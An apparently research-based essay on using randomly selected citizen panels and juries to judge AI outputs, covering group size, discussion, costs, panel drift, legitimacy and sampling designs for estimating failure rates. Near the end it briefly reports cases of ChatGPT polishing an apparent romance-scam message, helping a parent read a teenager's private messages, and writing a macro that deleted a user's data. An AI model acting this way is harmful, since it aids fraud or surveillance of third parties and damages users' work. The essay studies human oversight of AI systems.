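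Small groups also bias the estimated failure rate, and judging more outputs doesn't remove the bias. For a contentious system, for example, 80% of the public might condemn one output in 20, and 20% might condemn each of the rest. The true failure rate by majority would then be 5%. If one person judges each output, the estimate is 23%. With groups of three it is 14%, with groups of nine 6.8%, and with groups of 25 almost exactly 5%. Small groups overestimate the rate here because acceptable outputs are so much more common that wrongful condemnations far outnumber wrongful acquittals.

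In general, if a group gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ in either direction, a true rate of $p$ appears as

$$p+e(1-2p)$$

which is always closer to one half as long as $e$ is below one half. Most real outputs offend hardly anyone, so the distortion would usually be milder than in the example. Organisers can estimate $e$ by giving some outputs to two separate groups, which will disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of them if their mistakes are independent, and then correct the rate. Alternatively, they can report the average share of people who object. One rating per output estimates that without this distortion, but it is a different quantity from the failure rate.

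### What discussion adds to ratings

Most experiments on discussion use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether discussion helped. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) ran one with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

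The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. The 20 people in the four groups spent about 27 person-minutes on a question, including their first answers, while the 1,400 individuals spent 467. Reconsidering alone doesn't explain the gain, because answers to the questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%.

However, one group's answer was no better than the plain average of five people's first answers. The benefit appeared when the researchers combined several groups. Discussion had brought the members of each group closer together and moved the groups further apart, so each group contributed something new. If the same happens with AI outputs, a single group's verdict after discussion will be less predictable than the table of group sizes suggests, and organisers should pool several groups wherever a verdict matters.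 The result may well not carry over, because questions like the height of the Eiffel Tower have a definite answer, and averaging numbers is different from voting yes or no.

In *Cicero* (2018), online workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules make this harder than it sounds. Arguing with a partner by text chat raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading a written argument for the other answer raised it by 6.8 points. A discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, against 14 seconds for reading an argument, partly because workers had to wait for their partner's replies. Over the whole task, workers who chatted spent about 29 minutes and readers about four, so discussion gave about two and a half times the gain in accuracy for more than seven times the time. A panel with little time might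 do well to show its members the best argument on each side instead of holding a discussion.

Discussion is less likely to produce agreement on matters of taste or value. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had groups of three discuss cases on which exactly one member dissented. The cases concerned either facts in a sentence or sarcasm, and members could declare a case irresolvable. Whether they settled it depended on how far apart they were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued. Discussion could improve accuracy, but some disagreements remained. When outputs raise questions of value, organisers should expect many such disagreements and count the votes, since another 20 minutes of discussion may not change anyone's mind.

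In the closest of these experiments to a citizen panel, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024, *Better Together?*) asked 43 lay people whether Austria should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Eight groups of three to five people discussed it, and 12 people considered it alone. The groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against the system. The people working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks, but missed the exchange with others. Group sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes and individual ones 60, so a group of four used about seven person-hours, compared with one for a person working alone. This small study is some evidence that a person who judges alone with good materials isn't necessarily worse informed than a group.

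### Dividing a panel's time between ratings and verdicts

Konya and colleagues describe the choice of group size as a trade-off between scale and richness, by which they mean the depth, empathy and openness of the exchange. Juries of about ten people offer the most richness. Assemblies of about 100 offer somewhat less, and online systems that take in about 10,000 people lose much of the value of talking face to face. Richness falls because every new participant brings another view to hear. With a few hundred people, nobody has time to consider all the views, and no moderator can keep track of which ones deserve more discussion.

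A panel can use different numbers of judges for its two kinds of work. To estimate a failure rate, it should collect a few quick ratings on each of many outputs. For a binding verdict on one output, as when somebody harmed by a chatbot's advice complains, it should use as many members as it can, have them discuss the output in small groups, and pool their votes. In deliberative polling, a similar format from the late 1980s that Konya and colleagues describe, participants discuss in small moderated groups, question experts in full session, and then answer the poll.

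The 50-person panel with 16 hours for judging could divide its time equally between rating outputs and discussing them. If a rating takes two minutes (a guess), eight hours yield 12,000 ratings, or three on each of 4,000 outputs. In the other eight hours, the whole panel could discuss 24 outputs in five groups, for 20 minutes each, and the ratings would help to choose which ones. Three randomly chosen people disagree with each other 72% of the time when the public splits 60–40, but only 3% of the time when 1% of the public objects. Split ratings are therefore a quick way to spot contested outputs. They would miss cases like the toddler's medicine, where all three raters overlook the same thing, so some of the 24 should come from the outputs on which the raters agreed. Members could also write down what they decided in a discussion for later raters to use. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), small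 groups of online workers did this by discussing their disagreements and turning them into guidelines.

People who mark outputs as acceptable or unacceptable on their own can still be deliberating to some degree. Konya and colleagues treat deliberation as a spectrum that begins with one person carefully weighing the options. A member who has heard the experts and argued over practice cases before rating outputs alone is well along that spectrum, and has thought about the matter much more than a typical poll respondent. But organisers should not publish these ratings as verdicts, and developers should not call them the panel's judgment, because a rating comes without the objections other people would have raised.

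A panel can also measure how much skipping discussion changes its verdicts. Members can write down their votes before each discussion, and the organisers can compare the majority before with the majority after. If discussion reverses 2% of verdicts on randomly chosen outputs, ratings made without it are a good substitute for most purposes. If it reverses 30%, those ratings don't measure the panel's considered judgment, and the organisers will have to pay for more discussion or judge fewer outputs.

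## Standing panels and rotating juries

Most of the cost of a one-off panel's verdicts comes from starting the panel up, so each verdict costs less when members stay longer. A standing panel keeps its members for months or years. A rotating jury refills its seats by lottery every week or so, which is only affordable if training is short. Practice may also make members better judges but less like the public they represent.

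### What long service saves

Suppose a panel trains for $d_L$ days and then judges for $d_J$ days, in groups of $m$ people who need $h$ hours per verdict. Each verdict then takes

$$mh\left(1+\frac{d_L}{d_J}\right)$$

person-hours. The Toronto Planning Review Panel advised the city's planning division from 2015 to 2017. Its 28 residents trained for four days and then held 11 full-day meetings, according to Česnulaitytė, so training would have added only 36% to the time per verdict, whereas an equal split between learning and judging doubles it. If they had judged AI outputs in three groups, for eight hours a day at 20 minutes each, they would have reached 792 verdicts.

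The 49 members of the City Observatory, the Madrid body that evaluated citizens' proposals, met for eight days in a year. If they had split into five groups and spent two days learning and six judging AI outputs, they could have reached 720 verdicts.

Chwalisz (2021), in *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy*, reports that three Canadian standing panels lost members over two years at about the same rate as one-off panels. Two of the standing panels were in Toronto, and the third advised Metrolinx, the regional transport authority. This is mildly encouraging, but three panels of about 30 people aren't much evidence, and 11 meetings in two years is a light load. Advising officials on one's own city is probably also more rewarding than reading chatbot replies.

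Such a light workload also makes a panel slow. Toronto's met about once every two months, so it would have produced 72 verdicts at each meeting, and the developer might have released a new model between meetings. Standing panels depend on their sponsors. Chwalisz reports a suggestion that they need at least three terms to become part of how an organisation works. Toronto's had two before the planning department changed leadership, and Metrolinx's had one, which ended during the first wave of Covid-19.

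### A jury that changes every week

Suppose a 12-seat jury takes new jurors every Monday, trains them for one day and has them judge for four. If the jury judges 18 outputs in a six-hour day, it reaches 72 verdicts a week. Over a year, 624 jurors would reach about 3,700 verdicts. If each juror is paid £75 a day, the rate in Involve's budget for a local assembly, payments come to £4,500 a week, or £62.50 a verdict.

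The table shows what happens if jurors stay longer. In every case, 12 jurors work five days a week, and all of them change at once.

| Length of service | Jurors a year | Verdicts a year, one training day | Payment per verdict | Verdicts a year, four training days | Payment per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 624 | 3,744 | £62 | 936 | £250 |
| 4 weeks | 156 | 4,446 | £53 | 3,744 | £62 |
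| 13 weeks | 48 | 4,608 | £51 | 4,392 | £53 |
| 52 weeks | 12 | 4,662 | £50 | 4,608 | £51 |

There is little financial reason to keep panel members for a year. With one day of training, a full year's service saves only about £12 a verdict. With four days of training, as in Toronto, weekly rotation wastes a lot of money, but a month's service avoids most of that waste.

The £62 excludes most of the cost, including running the lottery, facilitating the discussions, preparing the training, removing personal details from the outputs, and paying for a room, lunch and travel. Involve's figures for facilitators, support staff and venue, scaled down to 12 people, would add between £115 and £188 per verdict.

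Recruiting a Canadian or Australian panel, which Česnulaitytė puts at about 36 to 45 people, usually takes 10,000 to 20,000 letters. At that rate, recruiting 624 jurors would take between 140,000 and 350,000 letters a year. The number may be lower, because one mailing usually attracts more volunteers than a single panel can seat, and the rest could serve in later weeks. But a whole week is harder to give up than a few weekends, and £75 a day doesn't replace most people's wages, so a weekly jury could easily end up with too many retired people and too few parents of small children.

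In return, many more people take part. If people's rejection rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as in the previous section's invented example, chance differences in who serves give the estimated rejection rate a margin of error of 1.9 points with 28 people and 0.4 points with 624. For a single week's jury of 12, the margin is 2.8 points, so if the jury rejects 6% of outputs one week and 9% the next, the new jurors may be stricter. A standing panel is better at detecting a change in the system because the same people judge before and after, provided their standards haven't changed.

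### Advertising complaints in Australia

A few lay bodies already decide cases regularly, and their records are a better guide than hypothetical juries. The Community Panel of Ad Standards, Australia's advertising regulator, decides whether advertisements that people complain about break the industry's codes on matters such as sex, violence and language. Psihogios (2026), in *Ad Standards complaints jump 26%*, reports from the regulator's annual report that the panel assessed 254 advertisements in 2025, and that 91 advertisements broke the codes. The panel assessed 299 advertisements in 2024, according to Ad Standards' *Review of Operations* for that year, and between 249 and 353 in each of the four years before.

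The panel had 24 members in 2024. According to its recruitment notice (Ad Standards, 2022), each member can expect to attend 10 to 12 of the 24 meetings held each year, so about 10 to 12 people attend each one. Meetings take place by video and last about two hours, after one or two hours of preparation. At 2025's volume, the panel reviews between 10 and 11 advertisements per meeting. Each member therefore spends about 11 minutes per advertisement in the meeting, or 17 to 23 minutes including preparation.

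This partly supports the guess of 20 minutes per AI output, though an advertisement is often shorter than a chatbot conversation, and the members know the codes well. Each decision takes roughly three to four and a half person-hours, not counting two training days a year. Each member receives around A$500 a meeting, which comes to between A$470 and A$570 per advertisement for the whole group. That is several times what the imaginary jury is paid per verdict.

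The panel can make so few decisions because staff reuse old ones. In 2024 Ad Standards received 4,182 complaints, of which 2,624 were within its remit. Staff closed 1,328 of those because the panel had consistently dismissed complaints about the same issue, and another 209 because it had already considered the advertisement in an earlier year. Together these made up 59% of the complaints within the remit. Reusing decisions saves a great deal of work, but it makes mistakes harder to correct, because if the panel becomes too lenient about an issue, staff start closing complaints about it before the panel sees them.

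On average, 42 days passed between the first complaint about an advertisement and publication of the panel's decision. Part of the delay comes from giving the advertiser a chance to respond. An AI developer would presumably want the same chance.

Ad Standards chooses panel members by application rather than by lottery, and interviews suitable candidates. One group of six new members included a university student, a police officer, a food and nutrition expert, the head of a non-profit organisation and a gender expert, according to B&T's *Ad Standards announces new Community Panel members*. The group is varied, but a random draw would rarely produce one like it.

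### Taobao's public jury

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has run a lay jury on a far larger scale. Since 2012, users of its shopping site Taobao have been able to volunteer to settle disputes, such as whether a buyer should get a refund for goods that didn't match their description. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, obtained records of all the transaction disputes the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018. In that time, 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes on about 618,000 cases, or nearly 1,000 cases a day.

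A case ended as soon as one side had 16 votes for most of the period, or seven for about five months from August 2017. The median case took 73 minutes under the seven-vote rule, compared with 22 hours under the 16-vote rule and three to four days when Taobao's customer service handled disputes.

A citizen panel could use the same stopping rule for outputs that members rate individually, and stop collecting votes once one side has seven. That side would also have won if all 13 people had voted, so stopping early doesn't change the result. When 90% of people agree about an output, it takes fewer than eight raters on average to get seven matching votes.

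Taobao gained the rest of its speed by dropping features that define a citizen panel. Jurors read the evidence from both sides but voted without discussing it. They were volunteers rather than people selected from the whole public, and they had to have used the site for at least a year, have a good credit history and pass an exam. Buyers made up 80% of them. Alibaba gave jurors points and ranks instead of money.

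Taobao's jurors also shared the work very unequally. The median juror decided three cases, while the most active 10% cast more than 90% of the votes. The top 1%, about 1,555 people, cast more than 70%. Most votes therefore came from something closer to a standing panel of enthusiasts, even though the jury looks like a huge rotating one.

Lotteries and fixed hours would prevent this on a citizen panel. But an organiser who let members judge whenever they liked would probably get Taobao's pattern, even if the draw had been representative.

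### What jurors learn from experience

Taobao's sellers complained that a jury full of buyers favoured buyers. Taobao sent cases to jurors more or less at random, which let Kwan and colleagues test the complaint by comparing how buyers and sellers voted on the same case, so the merits of the case couldn't explain the difference. Sellers were about four percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. Since only about 40% of all votes went to sellers, this is a relative increase of roughly 10%. The bias was about a third larger in cases where the first few votes had been close.

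The gap was much larger among beginners and shrank with practice. A juror earned 10 points for each case, and the fitted relationship is approximately

$$\text{gap in percentage points} = 23.3 - 1.86\,\ln(1+\text{points})$$

The gap is about 23 points for jurors with no experience and just over one point for those with 133,547 experience points, a fall of about 95%. The median *vote* came from a juror with that much experience, which takes more than 10,000 cases to earn. But the median *juror* had about 141 experience points, and the formula gives a gap of 14 points at that level.

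A member of the rotating jury would judge 72 outputs in a week, and a member of a standing panel like Toronto's would judge 264 in two years. If outputs worked like Taobao's cases, the gap would be about 11 points for the rotating juror and 9 for the standing panel member. The standing panel's advantage is small because most of the improvement comes early. These figures are only illustrations, since the logarithm partly determines the curve's shape, and 20 minutes of discussion may teach a juror more than a quick solitary vote.

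Experienced jurors might have been less biased only because people with a grudge soon got bored and left. Kwan and colleagues therefore also followed the same jurors over time, and still found that their bias declined. In the seven-vote period alone, the decline was not statistically significant across all jurors, but it was clearer among those active on at least 100 days. So at least the regulars seem to have learned to be less biased. Experience may not reduce every kind of bias, though. Kwan and colleagues cite a study of professional judges by Shayo and Zussman (2011), which found no such link between experience and ethnic bias.

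Feedback made the bias worse. When jurors returned to the site, they saw how their last cases had ended. If the majority had ruled against a juror's side more often than the juror had, the juror favoured that side more strongly the next time. A one-standard-deviation increase in this mismatch raised the bias by about six points. Showing parents on a panel that the other members keep outvoting them might therefore make the parents more partisan.

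In simulations with the seven-vote rule, individual bias changed the result in at most about 2% of cases. Raising the threshold from seven votes to 16 more than doubled the number of votes but reduced that share by only 4% to 17%, because the extra voters were less experienced. Doubling the number of new recruits increased the share by 15% to 17%, because beginners displaced experienced jurors. Reserving the remaining votes for experienced jurors when the first five split three to two cut the effect of bias by 41% to 71%.

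A drawback of this last policy for a citizen panel is that it would give the most contested outputs to the people who have been away from ordinary life the longest. Kwan and colleagues also found that jurors agreed with the majority more often as they gained experience, which they interpret as better judging. But most votes came from experienced jurors, so agreeing with the majority largely meant agreeing with other experienced jurors. Agreement would also rise if the group were slowly developing its own standards.

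### Drift from the public

Ad Standards regularly asks the public about advertisements that its panel has already judged. *Community standards research* summarises ten years of these surveys, up to 2017, when the panel was called a board. A majority of the public agreed with the panel on 51% of decisions and disagreed on 22%, and opinion was mixed on the other 27%. The 22% consists of 13% where the public thought the panel was too lenient and 9% where they thought it was too strict.

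Agreement also depended heavily on the subject. It was 71% for exploitative or degrading sexual images and 62% for violence, but only 10% for discrimination, where the board was stricter than the public.

These figures don't prove that the members drifted. The members were never a random sample, and they had studied the codes, whereas most survey respondents hadn't. Ad Standards' *Community Perceptions Research* (2021) shows how much reading the code can change people's judgments. Its respondents judged advertisements before and after reading the relevant part of the code. Before reading it, 54% found an LTD Rentals commercial, which some thought treated elderly people like animals, acceptable and 29% found it unacceptable. Afterwards, 41% found it acceptable and 43% unacceptable. The panel had upheld the complaint, so it looked out of touch with respondents' first impressions, but they were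 almost evenly split once they had read the code.

In other cases, reading the code made little difference. The panel had cleared a shopfront display by the lingerie chain Bras N Things, but 60% of respondents found it unacceptable before reading the code and 59% did afterwards. The panel had also cleared two other advertisements with sexual images that most respondents still found unacceptable after reading the code.

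Ad Standards had already reported that the public was consistently more conservative than the board on sex and language in the ten years to 2017. It discusses such findings with members during training, but the gap evidently remained in 2021, even though new members had joined on fixed terms. The cause may lie in how Ad Standards picks members, how it trains them or how earlier decisions guide later ones, and shorter terms alone would fix none of these.

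### Strain and capture

People who judge outputs for months are likely to tire and take shortcuts. A member who has seen 300 replies about medication may start to recognise the type and stop reading the details. Toronto's low drop-out rate doesn't rule this out, because people can keep attending after they have stopped paying attention. Organisers could check by slipping in outputs that the panel judged months earlier. If members increasingly contradict their earlier verdicts, they are either tired or changing their minds, and a fresh group's verdicts could help to show which.

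Some outputs will be disturbing, such as conversations about suicide, abuse or violence. If one output in 50 is like this, a weekly juror would see one or two, a Toronto-style member about five, and someone judging full-time for a year more than 90. Rotation reduces how much each person sees, but it exposes more people who never expected it. Members should be able to decline such material, but those who decline may be the ones who object to it most strongly, which would leave a panel that is too tolerant. It would be better to warn people before the lottery and to replace anyone who declines with someone similar.

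A lottery offers some protection against capture by an interested party. Chwalisz points out that members need no campaign money and owe nobody their seats. But a panel that sits for two years has time to form ties. Some Toronto and Metrolinx members went on to volunteer for the authority they had advised, and one became a facilitator at MASS LBP, the firm that ran the panels. Chwalisz counts this as a benefit to democracy, and for a planning panel it probably is. It would be harder to see as a benefit if members of a panel that judged an AI company's products went on to work for the company.

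AI developers could pay for panels through a common fund without corrupting their judgments. Australian advertisers fund the system that judges their ads through a levy of 0.05% on their media spending, but the panel takes no instructions from Ad Standards' management or the advertisers' association. Whoever writes the briefings and chooses the outputs would still have more influence than any individual member, and rotating the members would not change that. A weekly jury may even depend more on its briefing, because its members never have time to learn where the briefing is wrong.

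### Staggered terms and fresh panels

A panel loses its experience if all its members leave at once. Ad Standards avoids this by staggering appointments. Chwalisz describes how Bogotá's city council did something similar with two successive citizens' assemblies on urban planning. Eighteen of the second assembly's 60 members had served on the first.

The weekly jury could also stagger its terms. If jurors served for two weeks, six new ones could start each Monday and train while the other six judged. The jury would then work every weekday of the year and reach 4,680 verdicts with 312 jurors, at £50 per verdict in juror payments. Only six people would judge on Mondays, which is a rather small group, and the jury would need a rule for ties because six and 12 votes can both split evenly.

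But experienced jurors also pass on their habits. If they tell newcomers that the jury always accepts a certain kind of reply, the newcomers may go along with it, and the drift continues after the jurors who started it have left. So an organiser also needs people who have never met the panel to check its judgments occasionally.

In a check for drift, a fresh panel gets the same training as the standing panel and judges the same outputs, in groups of the same size and without seeing the earlier verdicts. Some disagreement is normal, since even two fresh groups would differ on close calls, so the direction of the disagreement is more informative than the amount. Suppose the two panels disagree on 40 of 240 outputs. Without drift, each should be stricter on about 20 of them. If the fresh panel is stricter on 28 and the standing panel on 12, the standing panel has probably become too lenient,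 because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. This calculation ignores the possibility that the fresh panel happens to be strict, so several small fresh groups are safer than one.

The fresh panel costs as much as any other one-off panel, which might limit the check to once or twice a year. But it helps separate the effects of training from those of long service, which a survey of the untrained public can't do. If the public disagrees with a standing panel, the reason may be what the members learned in training. The fresh panel has been trained too, so if it disagrees, the more likely cause is the standing panel's long service.

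If the panel has drifted, experience at Ad Standards suggests that telling the members may not be enough, and the Taobao results suggest that it could even backfire. Replacing members sooner is probably more effective. The organisers could also keep the panel and adjust its failure rate for the measured leniency, but that wouldn't correct any individual verdict.

### Whether users accept lay verdicts

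Even a well-run panel may not convince the people who use the system. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 93 American Facebook users each saw four decisions to remove a controversial post or leave it up. The researchers chose the post and the decision at random, and varied who had supposedly made the decision: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of Facebook users. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and thought it fair. Their total scores could vary over a range of 20 points.

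Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had expected the jury to do best. The differences between juries, algorithms and contractors were too small to interpret. When participants compared all four directly, 41% called the experts the most trustworthy and 28% the jury. Many worried that jurors would impose their own views or that nobody would vet them properly.

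Participants in this experiment seemed to trust experts more than people like themselves, even though the researchers said little about who the experts were. One participant asked what they were experts in. The result is awkward for advocates of citizen panels such as Chwalisz, who writes that people have lost trust in experts but trust people like themselves.

Still, the study provides little evidence about trained panels. The descriptions were deliberately short, and nobody watched a jury hear evidence or discuss a case. The participants' complaints were largely about unprepared jurors, so a panel that trains for several days and publishes its reasons might do better. Pan and colleagues suggest adding an expert to a jury to guide its discussion, and citizen panels already hear from experts. The sample was also small and more educated than the American public, and the study used only posts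 on which people strongly disagreed.

Participants' opinion of the post affected the score much more than who made the decision. Moving from strong disagreement with a decision to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and juries. When a question divides the public evenly, a panel's verdict will therefore seem illegitimate to many people no matter who sits on the panel.

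## Choosing which outputs the panel sees

A panel with time for 240 verdicts could judge a random sample of everything an AI system wrote, of the outputs a filter flagged, or of the outputs users complained about. The work is much the same in each case, but the verdicts support very different conclusions. Statisticians use the term "sampling design" for the rule that sets each output's probability of reaching the panel.

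### What a random sample can show

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of reaching the panel. If the panel rejects 10% of 240 outputs, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points either way. When the panel judges $n$ outputs out of $N$, the full formula also multiplies that margin by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

For a small firm whose chatbot wrote 2,400 replies last month, this factor is 0.95, and the margin shrinks to 3.6 points. For 2.5 billion replies, the factor is 0.99999995.

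A margin of 3.8 points is good enough when the failure rate is 10%, but it would be useless at 0.1%. When failures are rare, precision depends on how many the panel finds, and estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes close to 100. Finding that many takes about 860 verdicts if 10% of outputs fail and about 96,000 if 0.1% do.

Often the panel will find no failures, as in the earlier example of 300 clean verdicts. Surgeons have the same problem with a new operation that hasn't gone wrong yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple formula for such cases, often called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$. So $3/n$ is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably possible after $n$ clean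 results. The approximation works for $n$ above 30. For 240 clean verdicts, the limit is 1.25%, or about 31 million of ChatGPT's outputs a day.

A panel would need about 3 million verdicts, with no failures found, to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. Five groups that together reach 120 verdicts a day would take 25,000 days, or 68 years of working every day. They would also have to make almost no mistakes, because if they wrongly rejected one acceptable output in 1,000, they would report 3,000 failures by a perfect system.

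### Looking where failures are likely

Suppose that 0.1% of outputs fail, and that a cheap filter flags 1% of outputs, which contain 80% of the failures. The flagged outputs and the rest form two strata, or groups that organisers can sample at different rates. The failure rate is 8% among flagged outputs and about 0.02% among the rest. The table shows three ways to divide 240 verdicts between the two strata, starting with a simple random sample.

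| Verdicts on flagged outputs | Verdicts on the rest | Failures the panel can expect to find | Highest possible failure rate in the rest, if the panel finds none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | about 238 | 0.24 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 40 | 16 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 200 | 3.2 | 1.5% |

The random sample has a 79% chance of containing no failures, in which case the panel learns little about what goes wrong. With 200 verdicts on flagged outputs, the panel can expect to see 16 failures. It can also estimate that the flagged outputs contain between one and three million failures a day, so the whole system must produce at least a million a day.

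But this design gives no useful upper limit on the number of failures. If the panel finds no failures in forty unflagged outputs, that is still consistent with a failure rate of 7.5% among unflagged outputs, or about 186 million failures a day, when the true number is half a million. The random sample would give a developer better evidence that failures are rare overall, even though the panel would probably find none in it.

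To estimate the overall rate from two strata, organisers multiply each stratum's rate by its share of all outputs and add the results. If the panel rejects 16 of the 200 flagged outputs and none of the 40 unflagged ones, the estimate is 0.08%, which happens to be close to the true rate. But each verdict on an unflagged output counts about 500 times as much as one on a flagged output. If the panel rejected one of those 40, the estimate would rise to 2.6%.

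Neyman allocation, the textbook rule for dividing verdicts among strata, gives each stratum a number proportional to its share of outputs times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the stratum's failure rate. In this example, the flagged outputs get 39 verdicts and the rest get 201, because the rest is 99 times larger. In theory, those 240 verdicts are as precise as 850 random ones. But the panel would almost certainly find no failures among the 201, and organisers would need to know the failure rates before they started. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call the rule generally infeasible for monitoring AI models because estimating those rates would take a lot of labelled data. They instead sample each stratum in proportion to its size.

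The filter's quality is also hard to check. To confirm that the filter catches 80% of failures, a panel has to find some of the failures the filter misses. These occur about once in 5,000 unflagged outputs, so finding ten would take around 50,000 verdicts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a milder case of this problem. The researchers used an automated scanner to look for violations in records of AI agents at work, and they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each test. But they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide margins of error.

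Strata can also be topics. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling mental health crises at a higher rate than other conversations if they are a small but critical share. If they make up 5% of conversations, a random sample of 240 would include about 12. If the panel judged 60 of them instead, it could estimate their failure rate to within about 7.6 percentage points, assuming the rate is around 10%.

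Organisers then have to keep track of where each output came from. For example, *RealCompanion* (2026) tests how well AI systems understand people over long histories of real conversations. Its random sample contained only 40 messages that depended on something from much earlier, so the researchers added 364 more that they already knew to be of this kind. They used the extra messages to compare systems, but calculated how common such messages were from the random sample alone. Reweighting the 364 could not have produced a rate, because the researchers had picked them for being of this kind. If organisers instead draw at random from a flagged pile, they know each output's chance of selection and can correct for it.

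### Weighting by risk and severity

Organisers can also give every output its own chance of selection. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company draws a sample each day. An item's chance of selection depends on how many views it got and on a risk score from a safety model. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the same method applied to AI outputs would estimate the failure rate as

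$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

An output with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much, so oversampling risky outputs doesn't inflate the estimate. At Pinterest, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score made the margin of error about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. The few low-risk items in the sample then counted for so much that the estimate depended on which ones happened to be drawn. Every output also needs some chance of selection, however safe it looks, because no formula can correct for outputs the panel could never have seen.

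Organisers can sample outputs using a severity score, which measures how bad a failure would be, instead of a risk score, which measures how likely it is. For example, they might give replies about medication a weight of 100 and replies about recipes a weight of 1, and sample in proportion. The share that the panel rejects is then a severity-weighted failure rate, in which a bad reply about medication counts as much as 100 bad recipes. This may be closer to what the public cares about than the unweighted rate. But it misses serious harm in outputs that looked trivial beforehand, such as a recipe that uses a poisonous mushroom. The weights are also a value judgment, so there is a good case for letting the panel set them.

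### Disagreement between automated judges

An automated judge is an AI model that labels outputs cheaply, either by imitating human verdicts or by applying written criteria. Organisers could run several judges on every output and send the panel the outputs they label differently. This would find borderline cases, where a panel's verdict is most likely to settle an open question. Unless the results were reweighted, the developer would learn only how often the panel rejects borderline outputs. This method would also miss any failure that none of the judges detect, and such failures could be common if the judges were trained on similar data.

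Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested a related method on six datasets. They sampled cases according to scores such as a single model's uncertainty about its answer, then reweighted the results. For a model that misclassified 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen using both these scores and strata were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it do better than random. A model's uncertainty can therefore be a very good guide to its mistakes, but organisers should test this before relying on it.

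For AI agents, organisers could look for unusual behaviour. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that picks out actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others. In three tests, it led reviewers to a confirmed problem within the first four actions, after they had read text equal to less than 5% of an average record. This would save a lot of time for a panel of twelve, which would otherwise spend more than 80 person-hours reading one long record. However, the paper gives no failure rate, and the tool could overlook misbehaviour that all the agents share.

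### What complaints leave out

A panel could take its cases from complaints, as courts and regulators mostly do. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions to remove posts, leave them up or suspend accounts. Its staff are experts rather than randomly chosen citizens, but complaints determine which cases it sees. According to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, the body disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content.

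This doesn't mean that platforms get 59% of their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to challenge wrong decisions than right ones. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong, and people challenge wrong decisions $r$ times as often as right ones, then the share of wrong decisions among the challenges is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+1-p}$$

This comes to 59% if platforms are wrong 10% of the time and people challenge wrong decisions 13 times as often as correct ones. It is also 59% if platforms are wrong 0.1% of the time and people challenge wrong decisions about 1,400 times as often. We can't tell from the complaints alone which is closer to the truth.

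The figure also depends on who complains. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and it sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall figure would be about 54%. When platforms had left a post up, the centre disagreed with them in 70% of hate speech cases but only 31% of misinformation cases. A campaign about misinformation could therefore lower the overall figure even if platforms behaved the same way.

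Platforms also affected which cases it could review. In more than 7,000 other cases, they didn't supply the content, so it decided for the user by default. Counting those as disagreements would raise the figure from 59% to 88%.

Chatbot users may be even less reliable at reporting failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were only about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models, whereas the filter in the example above makes a failure 80 times as likely among the outputs it selects. Users seemed unable to notice some failures. Other failures harm somebody outside the conversation. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user was a scammer, they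 had no reason to complain about a good message. A parent who gets good instructions for reading a teenager's private messages has no reason to complain either.

Still, complaints contain information that other designs miss. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The macro deleted whole rows, and the problem was discovered only when the user came back to say that all the data had gone. A panel that saw only the code might well have approved it. People harmed by an output may also deserve a hearing, even if their case doesn't help to estimate anything.

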